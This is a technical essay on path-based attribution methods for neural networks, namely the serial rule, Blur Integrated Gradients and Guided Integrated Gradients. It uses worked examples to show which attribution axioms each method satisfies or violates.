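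Without Fanale's assumption of continuity, the conjecture fails for models that have second derivatives. One counterexample for two inputs starts with the straight-path credits, adds $M$ to the credit of $x_1$ and subtracts $M$ from the credit of $x_2$, where $M$ is the mixed derivative $\partial^2F/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ at the baseline. This rule satisfies all four axioms because the total doesn't change, the rule is linear, and $M$ is zero if the model ignores either input. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, it gives credits of $3/2$ and $-1/2$, as if the path had made one loop.

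But no average of paths of bounded length can reproduce this rule. For $F = \sin(kx_1)\sin(kx_2)/k$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the slopes never exceed 1 in size, so no input can receive more than $\ell$ from a path of length $\ell$. $M$ equals $k$, which can be arbitrarily large. This suggests that any proof of the original conjecture will need some form of continuity as an extra axiom. The example doesn't quite refute the conjecture, which also covers networks with kinks, where $M$ may not exist.

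## What happens if the serial rule is used to explain a network?

Machine-learning researchers adopted two of the three rules that Friedman and Moulin compared, as Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley, but seem to have passed over the serial rule. We searched the preprint literature and the web and found no paper that uses the serial path to explain a model. The closest mention is a footnote in *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023), which lists the serial rule with the other two as a cost-sharing method. Sun and Sundararajan take several axioms from Friedman and Moulin's article but do not include the serial rule among their candidate methods. The rule is therefore untested on real networks, but we can work out much of its behaviour from the definition.

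In cost sharing every path starts at zero and goes up. For attribution, feature $i$ has to start at $x_i'$ and move towards $x_i$, up or down, at unit speed until it arrives:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + s_i \min\big(t, |x_i - x_i'|\big), \qquad A_i = s_i \int_0^{|x_i - x_i'|} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,dt .$$

Here $s_i$ is $1$ if feature $i$ rises and $-1$ if it falls, and $t$ increases until the feature with the largest change reaches its final value.

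### The path on a photograph

With a black baseline, the image at time $t$ is the photograph with each pixel's brightness capped at $t$. Dark pixels reach their final values first, and the differences between bright pixels appear last. For example, at $t = 0.3$, three pixels with final values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 have values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. On the straight path, when the brightest of these pixels is at 0.3, the other two are at about 0.07 and 0.17, so the picture is dim but the ratios between pixel values are the same as in the photograph.

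In a colour image, the cap applies to the red, green and blue values separately, which changes the colours along the path. A red pixel with values $(0.9, 0.2, 0.1)$ is dark grey at $t = 0.1$ and dark yellow at $t = 0.2$, then turns red. The straight path keeps the pixel's hue the same. Capped photographs avoid the mixtures of black and original pixels that the one-at-a-time paths produce, but they don't look much like normal photographs either.

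The serial rule takes about as much computation as Integrated Gradients. An image with brightness levels from 0 to 255 needs at most 255 gradient evaluations, at one per level. But dark pixels get rougher estimates, because the estimate for a pixel at level 5 uses only five evaluations, whereas every evaluation on the straight path contributes to every pixel that changes.

### The axioms it keeps

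The path depends only on the baseline and the input, so completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance hold for smooth models, as they do for any such path. The corners where features stop changing don't affect this, because there are at most $n$ of them. NDP also holds because the path is monotone.

The serial path preserves symmetry. If two interchangeable features have equal baselines and equal final values, they move in the same direction at the same speed and stop together, so they are equal at every point on the path. A symmetric function has equal slopes in two features wherever those features are equal, so they receive equal credit. The serial path also satisfies the stronger symmetry axiom that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried, because exchanging two features' baselines and final values exchanges their routes.

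Lerma and Lucas give a counterexample to the claim that only the straight path preserves symmetry. They admit that their path is an artificial modification of a straight line, and they see no reason to adopt a curved path without a justification. The serial path is a more natural counterexample, and it does have a justification, although the part about people choosing their demands doesn't apply to pixels.

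### The axioms it loses

Sundararajan and Najmi compare Integrated Gradients with Baseline Shapley on $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(5,1)$. On the serial path, both features first rise together to 1, which raises the output from 0 to 8, and the serial rule attributes 4 to each. Then $x_1$ rises alone to 5, and the rule attributes the remaining 208 to it.

| Method | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
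|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 180 | 36 |
| Baseline Shapley | 170 | 46 |
| Serial path | 212 | 4 |

Proportionality requires a ratio of 5 to 1, and the serial path gives 53 to 1. The same numbers violate symmetric monotonicity. The two features have identical slopes everywhere, so this axiom requires equal credit per unit of change, but $x_1$ gets 42.4 per unit and $x_2$ gets 4. The serial path satisfies the axiom only when we compare the same feature in two models. If the second model has the steeper slope in that feature everywhere, the feature gets at least as much credit per unit in that model as in the first, because both models use the same path. *Explaining Risks* (2025), a paper on financial models, reports the same restriction for Baseline Shapley.

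The credits can also depart from proportionality in the other direction. Suppose the output is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, which stops rising once the sum reaches 1. For the same input, the straight path gives $5/6$ to $x_1$ and $1/6$ to $x_2$. On the serial path, the output levels off when both features are at $1/2$, so each gets $1/2$, even though $x_1$ changes five times as much as $x_2$. If an image classifier's output levels off on the serial path while all the pixels are still changing at the same speed, their final brightness has no effect on their credits.

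The serial rule also partly violates scale invariance, as the unit changes in cost sharing showed. Changing a feature's zero point or reversing its sign doesn't change the credits, so a temperature gets the same credit in Celsius as in kelvins. But switching to Fahrenheit can change every feature's credit, because Fahrenheit degrees are smaller.

### When do units matter?

Multiplying all the features and their baselines by the same number only changes how long the path takes, so pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 get the same credits as pixels on a scale from 0 to 255. If preprocessing divides each colour channel by a different number, defining the path on the raw pixels keeps the credits the same.

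A table that mixes years and dollars has no such common unit. Suppose the baseline is a 40-year-old who earns \$40,000, the input is a 50-year-old who earns \$60,000, and the output is the product of the two changes, scaled to rise from 0 to 1. If we record income in dollars, age reaches its final value when income has risen by only \$10, and age gets a credit of 0.00025. With income in thousands of dollars, age gets 0.25. In tens of thousands, it gets 0.9. The straight path gives 0.5 in every case. Sun and Sundararajan find scale invariance especially compelling in attribution for this reason. They point out that even the same quantity can come in two units, such as a basketball player's accuracy, which may be a percentage or a fraction.

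We could put the features in a common unit by dividing each one by its standard deviation in the training data. Switching from dollars to thousands of dollars would then leave the credits unchanged, but a few very rich people in the data could change everyone's explanation. Two interchangeable features with different standard deviations would also move at different speeds, which breaks symmetry preservation. Dividing each feature by its own change avoids both problems, but then all the features arrive at the same time, so the path is straight.

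The serial path handles one kind of re-encoding better than the straight path. Suppose all features have the same unit and baseline, and we apply one increasing function $\varphi$ to all of them. Since $\varphi(\min(t, x_i)) = \min(\varphi(t), \varphi(x_i))$ for features that rise from zero, the serial path in the new encoding passes through the same inputs as before. For example, analysts often replace a count $x$ with $\log(1 + x)$. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,3)$, the serial credits are $1/2$ and $5/2$ with or without the logarithm. The straight-path credits are $3/2$ each for the raw counts, but $4/3$ and $5/3$ for their logarithms.

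### What is demand monotonicity worth here?

Demand monotonicity was the serial rule's main advantage over the straight path in cost sharing. Sundararajan and Najmi adapt it to models by applying it only to features whose increase never lowers the model's output. If such a feature rises and nothing else changes, its credit must not fall. The serial path satisfies this restricted version even if the model is not monotone in its other features. When a feature already above its baseline rises further, the path is unchanged up to the point where the feature reaches its old value, and the rest of its rise can only add credit.

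The restriction is unavoidable because, when only one feature differs from the baseline, completeness makes its credit equal to the change in output, so its credit falls whenever the output falls. In an image classifier, brightening a pixel may raise the score for one picture and lower it for another, so the axiom applies to few pixels, if any.

Under the serial rule, if feature 2 already changes more than feature 1, changing it further has no effect on feature 1's credit. This property also holds for every model, monotone or not. In cost sharing it protects small users from big ones, but feature attribution has no such need, and the result can be odd. Let $x_1$ be a switch that goes from 0 to 1 and multiplies a signal $x_2$. If the signal goes from 0 to 1, the output is 1 and the switch gets a credit of $1/2$. If the signal goes from 0 to 100, the output is 100 and the switch still gets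 $1/2$, even though turning it off would remove the whole output. The straight path gives the switch 50 in the second case.

Demand monotonicity matters more in finance, where analysts often know the direction of an effect in advance. *Explaining Risks* counts monotonicity among the most important kinds of domain knowledge in the field. A lender may require that predicted risk never fall as missed payments rise. It would be awkward to tell an applicant with more missed payments that those payments contributed less to the rejection. Integrated Gradients can produce such an explanation but Baseline Shapley can't, as *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) also points out.

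Demand monotonicity fails only for some models. Sun and Sundararajan note that every scale-invariant path method, including the straight path, satisfies it when marginal costs are increasing, and they credit J. Redekop with noticing this for the straight path in 1996. In attribution terms, a feature's credit can't fall as the feature grows if neither the model's output nor its slope in that feature ever decreases along the way. The axiom can fail for models that level off, and predicted probabilities have to level off somewhere.

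But a lender's data usually mix years, dollars and counts, so the serial path would make the credits depend on units. Baseline Shapley seems the better choice there because its credits don't depend on units. The serial path would suit a monotone model whose inputs are all in one unit, such as a risk model that takes only dollar amounts.

### Ties between moving features

At time $t$, every feature that is still moving is $t$ away from its baseline. Two features that rise from the same baseline are therefore equal until one of them stops, even if their final values differ. This is a problem for $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which has no partial derivatives where $x_1 = x_2$. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, the serial path follows the line $x_1 = x_2$ as far as $(1,1)$, so the credits are undefined. The straight path leaves that line immediately, and $x_2$ gets the full credit of 3 because it is larger the rest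 of the way.

Convolutional networks can have this problem on a large scale. When the cap is at $t$, every region of the photograph brighter than $t$ is a flat patch of grey. A convolutional filter computes the same function at each position, so it gives identical activations at neighbouring positions inside the patch. If a max-pooling layer then takes the largest activation in each small window, several activations tie for the largest. The straight path also creates ties between pixels with the same final value, such as those in an overexposed sky, but the serial path creates them even between pixels whose final values are quite different.

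Gradient software usually still returns a number at a tie, chosen by convention, so the credits depend on how the network computes the maximum. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that a network can compute $\max(x_1, x_2)$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$. Under the common convention that a ReLU's slope at zero is 0, $x_2$ gets all the credit up to $(1,1)$, and the totals are $(0, 3)$. If the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ instead, the totals are $(1, 2)$. The two networks compute the same function, so implementation invariance fails in practice.

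Smoothing the maximum gives a defined answer. Replacing the ReLU with the function $\ln(1 + e^{\alpha z})/\alpha$ turns either formula into

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\big(e^{\alpha x_1} + e^{\alpha x_2}\big),$$

which has a slope of $1/2$ in each feature wherever $x_1 = x_2$. The feature $x_1$ then gets exactly $1/2$ for every $\alpha$, and the credit of $x_2$ approaches $5/2$ as $\alpha$ grows. These happen to be the Shapley-Shubik credits. On the straight path, the smoothed credits converge to $(0,3)$, the same as without smoothing.

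But smoothing doesn't fully restore implementation invariance. Applying a ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so a network could also compute the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)) + x_2$. If we smooth both ReLUs, the inner one outputs $\ln(2)/\alpha$ at a tie instead of 0. The outer ReLU then has slope $2/3$ and the inner one has slope $1/2$, so the slope in $x_1$ is their product, $1/3$. As $\alpha$ grows, the credits converge to $(1/3, 8/3)$.

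Another remedy is to shift the baseline slightly so that the features are no longer tied. If $x_1$ starts a tiny amount above $x_2$, the credits are close to $(1, 2)$, and if it starts a tiny amount below, they are close to $(0, 3)$. The result of a single shift is therefore arbitrary, but averaging over many small random shifts gives about $(1/2, 5/2)$. For a ReLU network, almost every such shift avoids the undefined slopes, so the average doesn't depend on how the network computes the function, but each shift requires its own set of gradient evaluations.

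## Which axioms does a blurring path give up?

Unlike the serial path, Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG) takes into account where a pixel sits in the picture. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) introduced the method in *Attribution in Scale and Space*. Its path starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and gradually sharpens it.

### From blurred to sharp

Gaussian blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, with weights that follow a bell curve. If $x_j$ is the value of pixel $j$ in the original picture and $d_{ij}$ is its distance from pixel $i$, the blurred value of pixel $i$ is

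$$L_i(\alpha) = \sum_j \frac{1}{\pi\alpha}\, e^{-d_{ij}^2/\alpha}\, x_j .$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the amount of blur. It equals $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the bell curve in pixels. The path runs from a large $\alpha$ down to zero, and the credits are the usual path integral:

$$A_i = \int_{\alpha_{\max}}^{0} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(L(\alpha)\big)\, \frac{dL_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

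In theory the path starts at infinite blur, but in practice the user picks a largest value $\alpha_{\max}$. Xu and colleagues advise making it large enough that the most blurred picture contains no information. Small features disappear first, though contrast also affects when a feature disappears. If $\alpha_{\max}$ is too small, whatever the network still detects in the most blurred picture gets no credit, because the credits add up to $F(x) - F(L(\alpha_{\max}))$.

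Xu and colleagues consider Blur IG's lack of a baseline parameter an advantage. Users can no longer choose any baseline they like, but the baseline still depends on $\alpha_{\max}$ and on how the software treats the picture's edges. If the software treats everything outside the picture as black, brightness leaks out and the blurred copy tends towards black as the blur increases. If it mirrors the picture at the edges, the copy tends towards the picture's average colour.

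An approximation of the integral can be poor if it takes few steps at low blur, although the exact integral doesn't depend on the spacing of the steps. The published formula spaces the values of $\alpha$ evenly. With a largest $\sigma$ of 30 pixels, $\alpha_{\max}$ is 1,800, so the last of 100 steps goes from $\alpha = 18$ to 0, or from $\sigma = 3$ to a sharp picture. Nearly all the fine detail appears in that one step. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, found that the picture hardly changes along most of the Blur IG path and sharpens mainly in about the last 10 per cent of the steps.

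### Credit by position and scale

Blurring spreads brightness in the same way that heat spreads through a metal plate. The equation is

$$\frac{dL_i}{d\alpha} = \frac{1}{4}\,(\nabla^2 L)_i ,$$

where the Laplacian $\nabla^2 L$ measures how much brighter a pixel's surroundings are than the pixel itself. At each level of blur, a pixel's credit therefore depends on the model's slope in that pixel and on how much the pixel stands out at that scale. Keeping the contributions from different levels separate shows both where the network finds its evidence and how coarse that evidence is.

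Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier. Most of the credit for "steel arch bridge" builds up between $\sigma = 6$ and $\sigma = 3$, and most for "maltese dog" between $\sigma = 3$ and $\sigma = 0$. The difference probably arises because the network needs fine detail to tell one breed from another. Size alone doesn't explain it, since dogs and bridges fill similar portions of the photographs.

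Completeness holds on every stretch of the path, so the total credit between two levels of blur is the difference between the network's outputs at those levels. Dividing that total among the pixels is the only step that requires gradients.

### The case for blurring

The main argument for Blur IG is that its path is meant to avoid adding features to the picture. Attribution methods alter the input and measure the effect on the output, so if an alteration accidentally adds a feature, the network may react to something that was never in the original picture. Xu and colleagues found that a straight path from random noise highlighted spurious patches in a photograph of a starfish. A black baseline adds no new peaks or dips in brightness, but it gives black pixels no credit, because their values never change along the path. On a path that starts from average grey, a black pixel changes and can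 receive credit.

To justify the Gaussian, they turn to scale-space theory, the mathematical study of signals at different levels of blur. Its causality axiom says that more blur must never make a local peak brighter or a local dip darker. Among methods that apply the same weights everywhere in the picture, they report, only Gaussian blurring satisfies this axiom together with three others:

- It changes continuously with the amount of blur.
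- It treats left and right, and horizontal and vertical, alike.
- Two blurs in a row have the same effect as one larger blur.

All four axioms are about the pictures on the path, so they don't determine whether the credits satisfy axioms such as symmetry preservation.

Causality is also a weaker guarantee than it seems, because blurring an image can create new peaks. Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, explains that blurring never increases the number of peaks and dips in a one-dimensional signal, but that in two dimensions it guarantees only that existing peaks don't rise and existing dips don't fall. For example, suppose a narrow ridge of brightness climbs from a broad, low hill to a higher one. The low hill isn't a peak, because the ridge leads upwards from it. Blurring wears the ridge down faster than the hill, so the hill can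 become a new peak.

For digital images, the formula for $L_i$ samples the bell curve at the pixels, which works well when $\sigma$ is above about 1. At smaller $\sigma$, the weights can add up to much more than 1. Rescaling them fixes the sum, but Lindeberg notes that increasing the blur can still create new peaks, even in one dimension. Weights that solve a discrete version of the heat equation avoid both problems.

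Even a blur that adds no peaks can make a network detect something new. When Xu and colleagues blurred a recording of a violin, the network's confidence moved from "violin" to "synthesizer" and then to "singing bowl". They take this as a sign that the path is natural, since those instruments do sound smoother. But it also means that the score changes partly because the network detects a different object, which is the problem they wanted to avoid.

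### What the path keeps

The path depends on the picture but not on the model, so linearity, dummy, implementation invariance and completeness hold for the same reasons as on any such path. The baseline for completeness is the blurred copy. Xu and colleagues claim scale invariance for path methods in general, as part of the uniqueness claim that needed NDP to repair it. The three-pixel calculations below show that their own path violates scale invariance. Lundstrom and colleagues add that the published definition of the axiom adjusts the model in the wrong direction.

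Because the baseline comes from the picture, it already contains the overall colour, so under completeness only departures from that colour can receive credit. If a picture is one uniform colour and blurring preserves that colour, every credit is zero, even if the network classifies the picture as sky with complete confidence. This fits Xu and colleagues' observation that Blur IG favours shape. In a photograph of a baboon, Blur IG emphasised the outline of the head and limbs, whereas the straight path from black emphasised the lighter parts.

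### Equal pixels, unequal credits

A row of three pixels is enough to show what a blurring path gives up. Suppose neighbouring pixels exchange brightness at a rate equal to the difference between them, and no brightness leaks out at the ends. This discrete heat flow stands in for Gaussian blur, and all three pixels approach their average as time goes to infinity. The path parameter $u$ runs from 0 for the fully blurred signal to 1 for the sharp one. As $u$ increases, the contrast between the left and right pixels grows in proportion to $u$, and the contrast between the middle pixel and the outer two grows in proportion to $u^3$, so fine detail appears late.

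For the signal $(1,1,0)$, the average is $2/3$ and the path is

$$L(u) = \left(\frac23 + \frac u2 - \frac{u^3}{6},\;\; \frac23 + \frac{u^3}{3},\;\; \frac23 - \frac u2 - \frac{u^3}{6}\right).$$

Let the model be $F = x_1x_2$, which ignores pixel 3. Its output rises from $4/9$ to 1, and the credits are

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 \left(\frac23 + \frac{u^3}{3}\right)\left(\frac12 - \frac{u^2}{2}\right)du = \frac{17}{72}, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 \left(\frac23 + \frac u2 - \frac{u^3}{6}\right)u^2\,du = \frac{23}{72}.$$

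Pixels 1 and 2 both go from $2/3$ to 1, and swapping them doesn't change the model, so symmetry preservation requires equal credits. But pixel 2 gets more credit because it sits next to the dark pixel and brightens mostly late, when pixel 1 is already bright.

Xu and colleagues deliberately set symmetry preservation aside, arguing that the axiom ignores where the two features are and so makes sense only for inputs without geometry, such as text. Blur IG does treat mirror images alike, so if the signal is $(1,0,1)$ and the model is $x_1x_3$, the two bright pixels get equal credit. But the model $x_1x_2$ doesn't depend on position, so the unequal credits reflect the geometry of the picture rather than the model.

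Pixel 3 gets no credit in this example, but removing it changes the credits of the other two. The signal becomes $(1,1)$, blurring has no effect, and both remaining credits become zero. Blur IG therefore violates dummy consistency, Friedman's requirement that removing a dummy leave the other shares unchanged. In a photograph, cropping out background that the network ignores can change the credits of all the remaining pixels.

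With limited blur, two equally bright pixels usually have different baselines, so symmetry preservation rarely applies to them. Violations are less common only because the axiom applies to fewer pairs of pixels.

### An unchanged pixel with a negative credit

For the signal $(1,2,0)$, the average is 1 and the path is

$$L(u) = \left(1 + \frac u2 - \frac{u^3}{2},\;\; 1 + u^3,\;\; 1 - \frac u2 - \frac{u^3}{2}\right).$$

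Pixel 1 starts and ends at 1 but brightens in between. Its credit for $F = x_1x_2$ is

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 (1 + u^3)\left(\frac12 - \frac{3u^2}{2}\right)du = -\frac18 ,$$

which leaves $9/8$ for pixel 2. On every monotone path from the baseline to the signal, pixel 1 stays at 1 and the output never falls. NDP therefore rules out negative credits, and the path violates it. An unchanged input also receives credit, which no monotone path allows.

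Splitting the path at the point where pixel 1 turns back shows where the negative credit comes from.

| Stretch of the path | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: pixels 1 and 2 both brighten to 1.19 | 0.197 | 0.225 | 1 to 1.422 |
| Fine: pixel 1 falls back to 1, pixel 2 reaches 2 | −0.322 | 0.900 | 1.422 to 2 |
| Whole path | −0.125 | 1.125 | 1 to 2 |

Pixel 1 raises the output at the coarse scale, where it belongs to the brighter half of the signal, and lowers it at the fine scale, where it is darker than its neighbour. A reader who sees the two scales separately can make sense of the negative number. But the usual heat map adds the scales together, so it shows negative credit for a pixel whose brightness is the same at both ends of the path.

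Such reversals should be common in photographs, since a pixel switches between brightening and darkening whenever its Laplacian changes sign. A pupil, for example, may brighten as a pale face emerges from a dark background and then darken as the eye comes into focus.

A blurred baseline doesn't require a blurring path. Google Cloud offers an option that cites Blur IG as its motivation but takes a straight line from the blurred picture to the original. For $x_1x_2$, the three approaches give these credits to pixels 1 and 2:

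| Path | Signal $(1,1,0)$ | Signal $(1,2,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring path | 17/72, 23/72 | −1/8, 9/8 |
| Straight path from the blurred signal | 20/72, 20/72 | 0, 1 |
| Straight path from black | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |

The straight path from the blurred baseline (second row) satisfies both symmetry preservation and NDP, so those two losses come from the blurring path rather than the baseline. But the intermediate images on the straight path are mixtures of the blurred and sharp images, so the credits no longer separate by scale.

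### Does Sensitivity(a) still mean anything?

Sensitivity(a) applies when the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature. If blurring preserves total brightness, this never happens, because when one pixel is brighter than its baseline, at least one other must be darker. Blur IG then satisfies the axiom only because the axiom never applies.

The problem that the axiom is meant to prevent can still occur. Take the signal $(1,2,0)$ again, with the model $F = 9x_2 - 8x_1x_2$. The output rises from 1 to 2. Pixel 1 doesn't change overall and the model ignores pixel 3, so pixel 2 should receive the credit. By linearity, we can compute the credits from the earlier ones:

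$$A_1 = -8\cdot\left(-\frac18\right) = 1, \qquad A_2 = 9\cdot 1 - 8\cdot\frac98 = 0 .$$

The pixel whose value equals its baseline gets all the attribution. This doesn't violate Sensitivity(a), because pixel 3, which has no effect on the output, also differs from its baseline.

When brightness can spread past the edges, the axiom applies again and can fail outright. Suppose everything outside the three pixels is black. With unlimited blur the baseline is $(0,0,0)$, so the signal $(0,1,0)$ differs from it only in pixel 2. As the signal sharpens, pixel 1 brightens and then returns to black, and the heat flow gives $\int L_1\,dL_2 = 1/8$. The output of the model $F = x_2 - 8x_1x_2$ goes from 0 to 1, but pixel 2 gets an attribution of $1 - 8\cdot\frac18 = 0$ and pixel 1 gets 1.

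### Rescaling one pixel

A blurring path gives up scale invariance. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, so a new unit or zero point for one pixel also affects its neighbours along the path. On the straight path from a chosen baseline, the same change affects only how that pixel's values are written.

If we measure pixel 1 of the earlier signal $(1,1,0)$ in half-units, the signal becomes $(2,1,0)$ and the model becomes $x_1x_2/2$. The average is now 1 and the path is $(1+u,\; 1,\; 1-u)$, so pixel 2 stays constant. The credits for pixels 1 and 2 change from $17/72$ and $23/72$ to $1/2$ and 0. Their total also changes, from $5/9$ to $1/2$, because the new baseline is a different picture in the original units. Changing how we measure a pixel that the model ignores can have a larger effect. If we keep the original units but move the zero point of pixel 3 so that its value reads 1 instead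 of 0, the signal becomes $(1,1,1)$ and all the credits become 0.

This failure is serious in theory but may matter little for photographs, because neighbouring pixels are measured in the same unit. If we multiply every pixel by the same number or add the same constant, each blurred picture changes in the same way, provided that the blur preserves uniform pictures, so the credits stay the same. The colour channels can even have different units, as long as we blur each channel separately. In this respect Blur IG is more tolerant than the serial path, which compares speeds across channels. Preprocessing that subtracts a different average from each pixel can change the credits, but blurring the picture before that step avoids the problem.

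Blurring sound is less straightforward. The network in the violin example takes a spectrogram, a grid that shows how loud each frequency is at each moment on a logarithmic scale. Blurring it averages the logarithms, which isn't the same as averaging the underlying magnitudes. The average of 1 and 100 is 50.5, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 10. The two axes of a photograph also measure the same kind of distance, while a spectrogram has time on one axis and frequency on the other. If we blur both equally, one 10-millisecond time step counts as the same distance as one frequency band, so a different grid could give different credits for the same sound.

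A table of ages and incomes has no natural distance between its columns, and reordering them would change which values blur together.

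## Which axioms does Guided Integrated Gradients give up?

The serial, straight and blurring paths depend only on the baseline and the input. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) make the path depend on the model's slopes as well. They call any method whose path depends on the model an adaptive path method. The Moulin-Shenker rule, which moves expensive goods slowly and cheap ones quickly, would also qualify.

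### The noise it targets

Integrated Gradients often gives credit to pixels that have nothing to do with the predicted object, such as the background behind a house finch. Kapishnikov and colleagues trace part of this noise to the straight path. They find that the gradient along this path is about ten times as large as the rate at which the output changes, so most of the gradient points in directions that the path doesn't take. In one photograph, the output barely changes over the last 70 per cent of the path, but the gradient stays large. The pixels' unwanted contributions often don't cancel out over the whole path, because the gradients at different points resemble each other.

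The two-feature model $F = x_1 + 6x_1(1-x_1)x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, shows the problem. Feature 2 has no effect on the output when $x_1$ is 0 or 1, so it is irrelevant at both the baseline and the input. But between them, the slope in $x_2$ is positive along the straight path, so $x_2$ gets an attribution of $\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,dt = 1$. That is the entire change in output, so $x_1$ gets 0. Guided Integrated Gradients (Guided IG) moves $x_2$ first, while its slope is zero, so $x_2$ gets 0 and $x_1$ gets 1.

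### Moving the flattest features first

Ideally, the path would minimise the total

$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \sum_{i=1}^n \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\right| dt .$$

This is the sum of the usual path integrals, but with absolute values inside, so that positive and negative contributions can't cancel. Finding the best path would require knowing the model's output everywhere. Guided IG instead makes a greedy choice at each step:

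1. Compute the partial derivative for every feature at the current point.
2. Among the features that haven't reached their final values, select those with the smallest absolute derivative.
3. Move the selected features towards their final values, at speeds proportional to their total changes, and hold the rest still.
4. Repeat until every feature has arrived.

An image has too many pixels to move one at a time, so the practical algorithm selects the 10 per cent with the smallest gradient magnitudes at each step. If these pixels all reach their final values before the step has covered its share of the total distance, the algorithm selects more using the same gradients. If it selected every pixel at each step, it would follow the straight path. It needs about as much computation as Integrated Gradients, but each step depends on the one before, so the steps for a single image can't run in parallel.

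The greedy choice can increase the noise it is supposed to reduce. For $F = x_1x_2 - x_1 + 2x_2$, again going from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the slopes at the baseline are $-1$ and $2$, so $x_1$ moves first.

| Path | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided IG ($x_1$ first) | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Straight | −1/2 | 5/2 | 3 |
| $x_2$ first | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Moving $x_2$ first would have been better, because the slope in $x_1$ would then have been zero when $x_1$ moved. But the algorithm uses only the current slopes.

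No path can have less noise than the absolute change in output, which is 2 here. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes a related axiom, no-cancellation completeness, which requires the absolute credits to add up to exactly that change. For some models, no path can satisfy this axiom. For example, every path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives $x_1 - x_2$ credits of 1 and −1, although the output is the same at both points. For a non-decreasing model, every monotone path has the minimum noise, so the objective doesn't determine which one Guided IG chooses.

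A path that moves some pixels and holds others back can pass through strange images. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues make the guided path pass through $K$ evenly spaced points on the straight path, called anchors, and run the algorithm separately on each of the $K+1$ segments. More anchors keep the path closer to the straight line, and they suggest 20 as a reasonable default. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) objects that anchors bring back the reliance on the noisy straight line that Guided IG was meant to avoid.

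### The axioms that hold

Kapishnikov and colleagues claim completeness, both sensitivity axioms, implementation invariance and symmetry preservation. All but the last are straightforward for the exact path.

Guided IG satisfies completeness and dummy for the same reasons as any other path method. Under the exact rule, removing a dummy also leaves the other credits unchanged, because dummies move first and don't affect the function's slope in the other features. Guided IG therefore satisfies Friedman's dummy consistency, which Blur IG violates. Implementation invariance holds because the path and the credits depend only on the function's derivatives.

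The path is monotone, with or without anchors, because features only ever move towards their final values. NDP therefore holds. The derivation of Sensitivity(a) from completeness in Guided Integrated Gradients also holds, though Lundstrom and colleagues showed that it can fail on paths where a feature reverses direction.

Guided IG also keeps average-cost pricing, an axiom the original paper doesn't mention. When a model depends only on the sum of its inputs, its slope at any given point is the same for every input. The algorithm then selects every feature at every step and follows the straight path, so the axiom holds.

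In practice, completeness is the most doubtful of these properties. Swain and Singhi (2024) measured the gap between the sum of the computed credits and the change in output on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*.

| Method | Relative error, 16 samples | Relative error, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.708 | 0.066 |
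| Blur IG | 0.886 | 0.114 |
| Guided IG | 0.786 | 0.612 |

With 128 samples, the straight path's error is close to the 5 per cent limit that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, while Guided IG's is still about 61 per cent. One likely reason is that Guided IG moves each pixel in larger steps. If only a tenth of the pixels move in a step, each must move about ten times as far as on the straight path to cover the same total distance, and its gradient can change a lot on the way. Swain and Singhi add that the path depends on the number and position of the samples. Taking more samples therefore changes the path as well as the accuracy of the integral along it.

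### Symmetry depends on exact ties

The proof that Guided Integrated Gradients preserves symmetry relies on interchangeable features having equal slopes whenever their current values are equal. The rule therefore selects both or neither, and if it selects both, they move at the same speed. Since they start equal, they stay equal and get the same credit.

Selecting the flattest 10 per cent of features doesn't necessarily invalidate this argument, because the published pseudocode selects every feature whose slope is at or below a threshold, even if ties push the number above 10 per cent. Software that sorted the features and took exactly the first tenth would have to break some ties arbitrarily. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, selecting one feature at a time would give credits of $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$ instead of $(1/2,1/2)$.

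Rounding errors can also separate two features that should tie. Suppose that both slopes are positive and that $x_1$ gets ahead of $x_2$ by a tiny amount $\delta$. The slopes then differ by approximately

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1} - \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2} \approx \left(\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1^2} - \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\right)\delta .$$

If the bracket is positive, the leading feature has the steeper slope, so it stays fixed while the other catches up. If the bracket is negative, the leading feature has the flatter slope and keeps moving until it reaches its final value. For $x_1x_2$ the bracket is $-1$, so even the smallest lead determines which feature gets all the credit.

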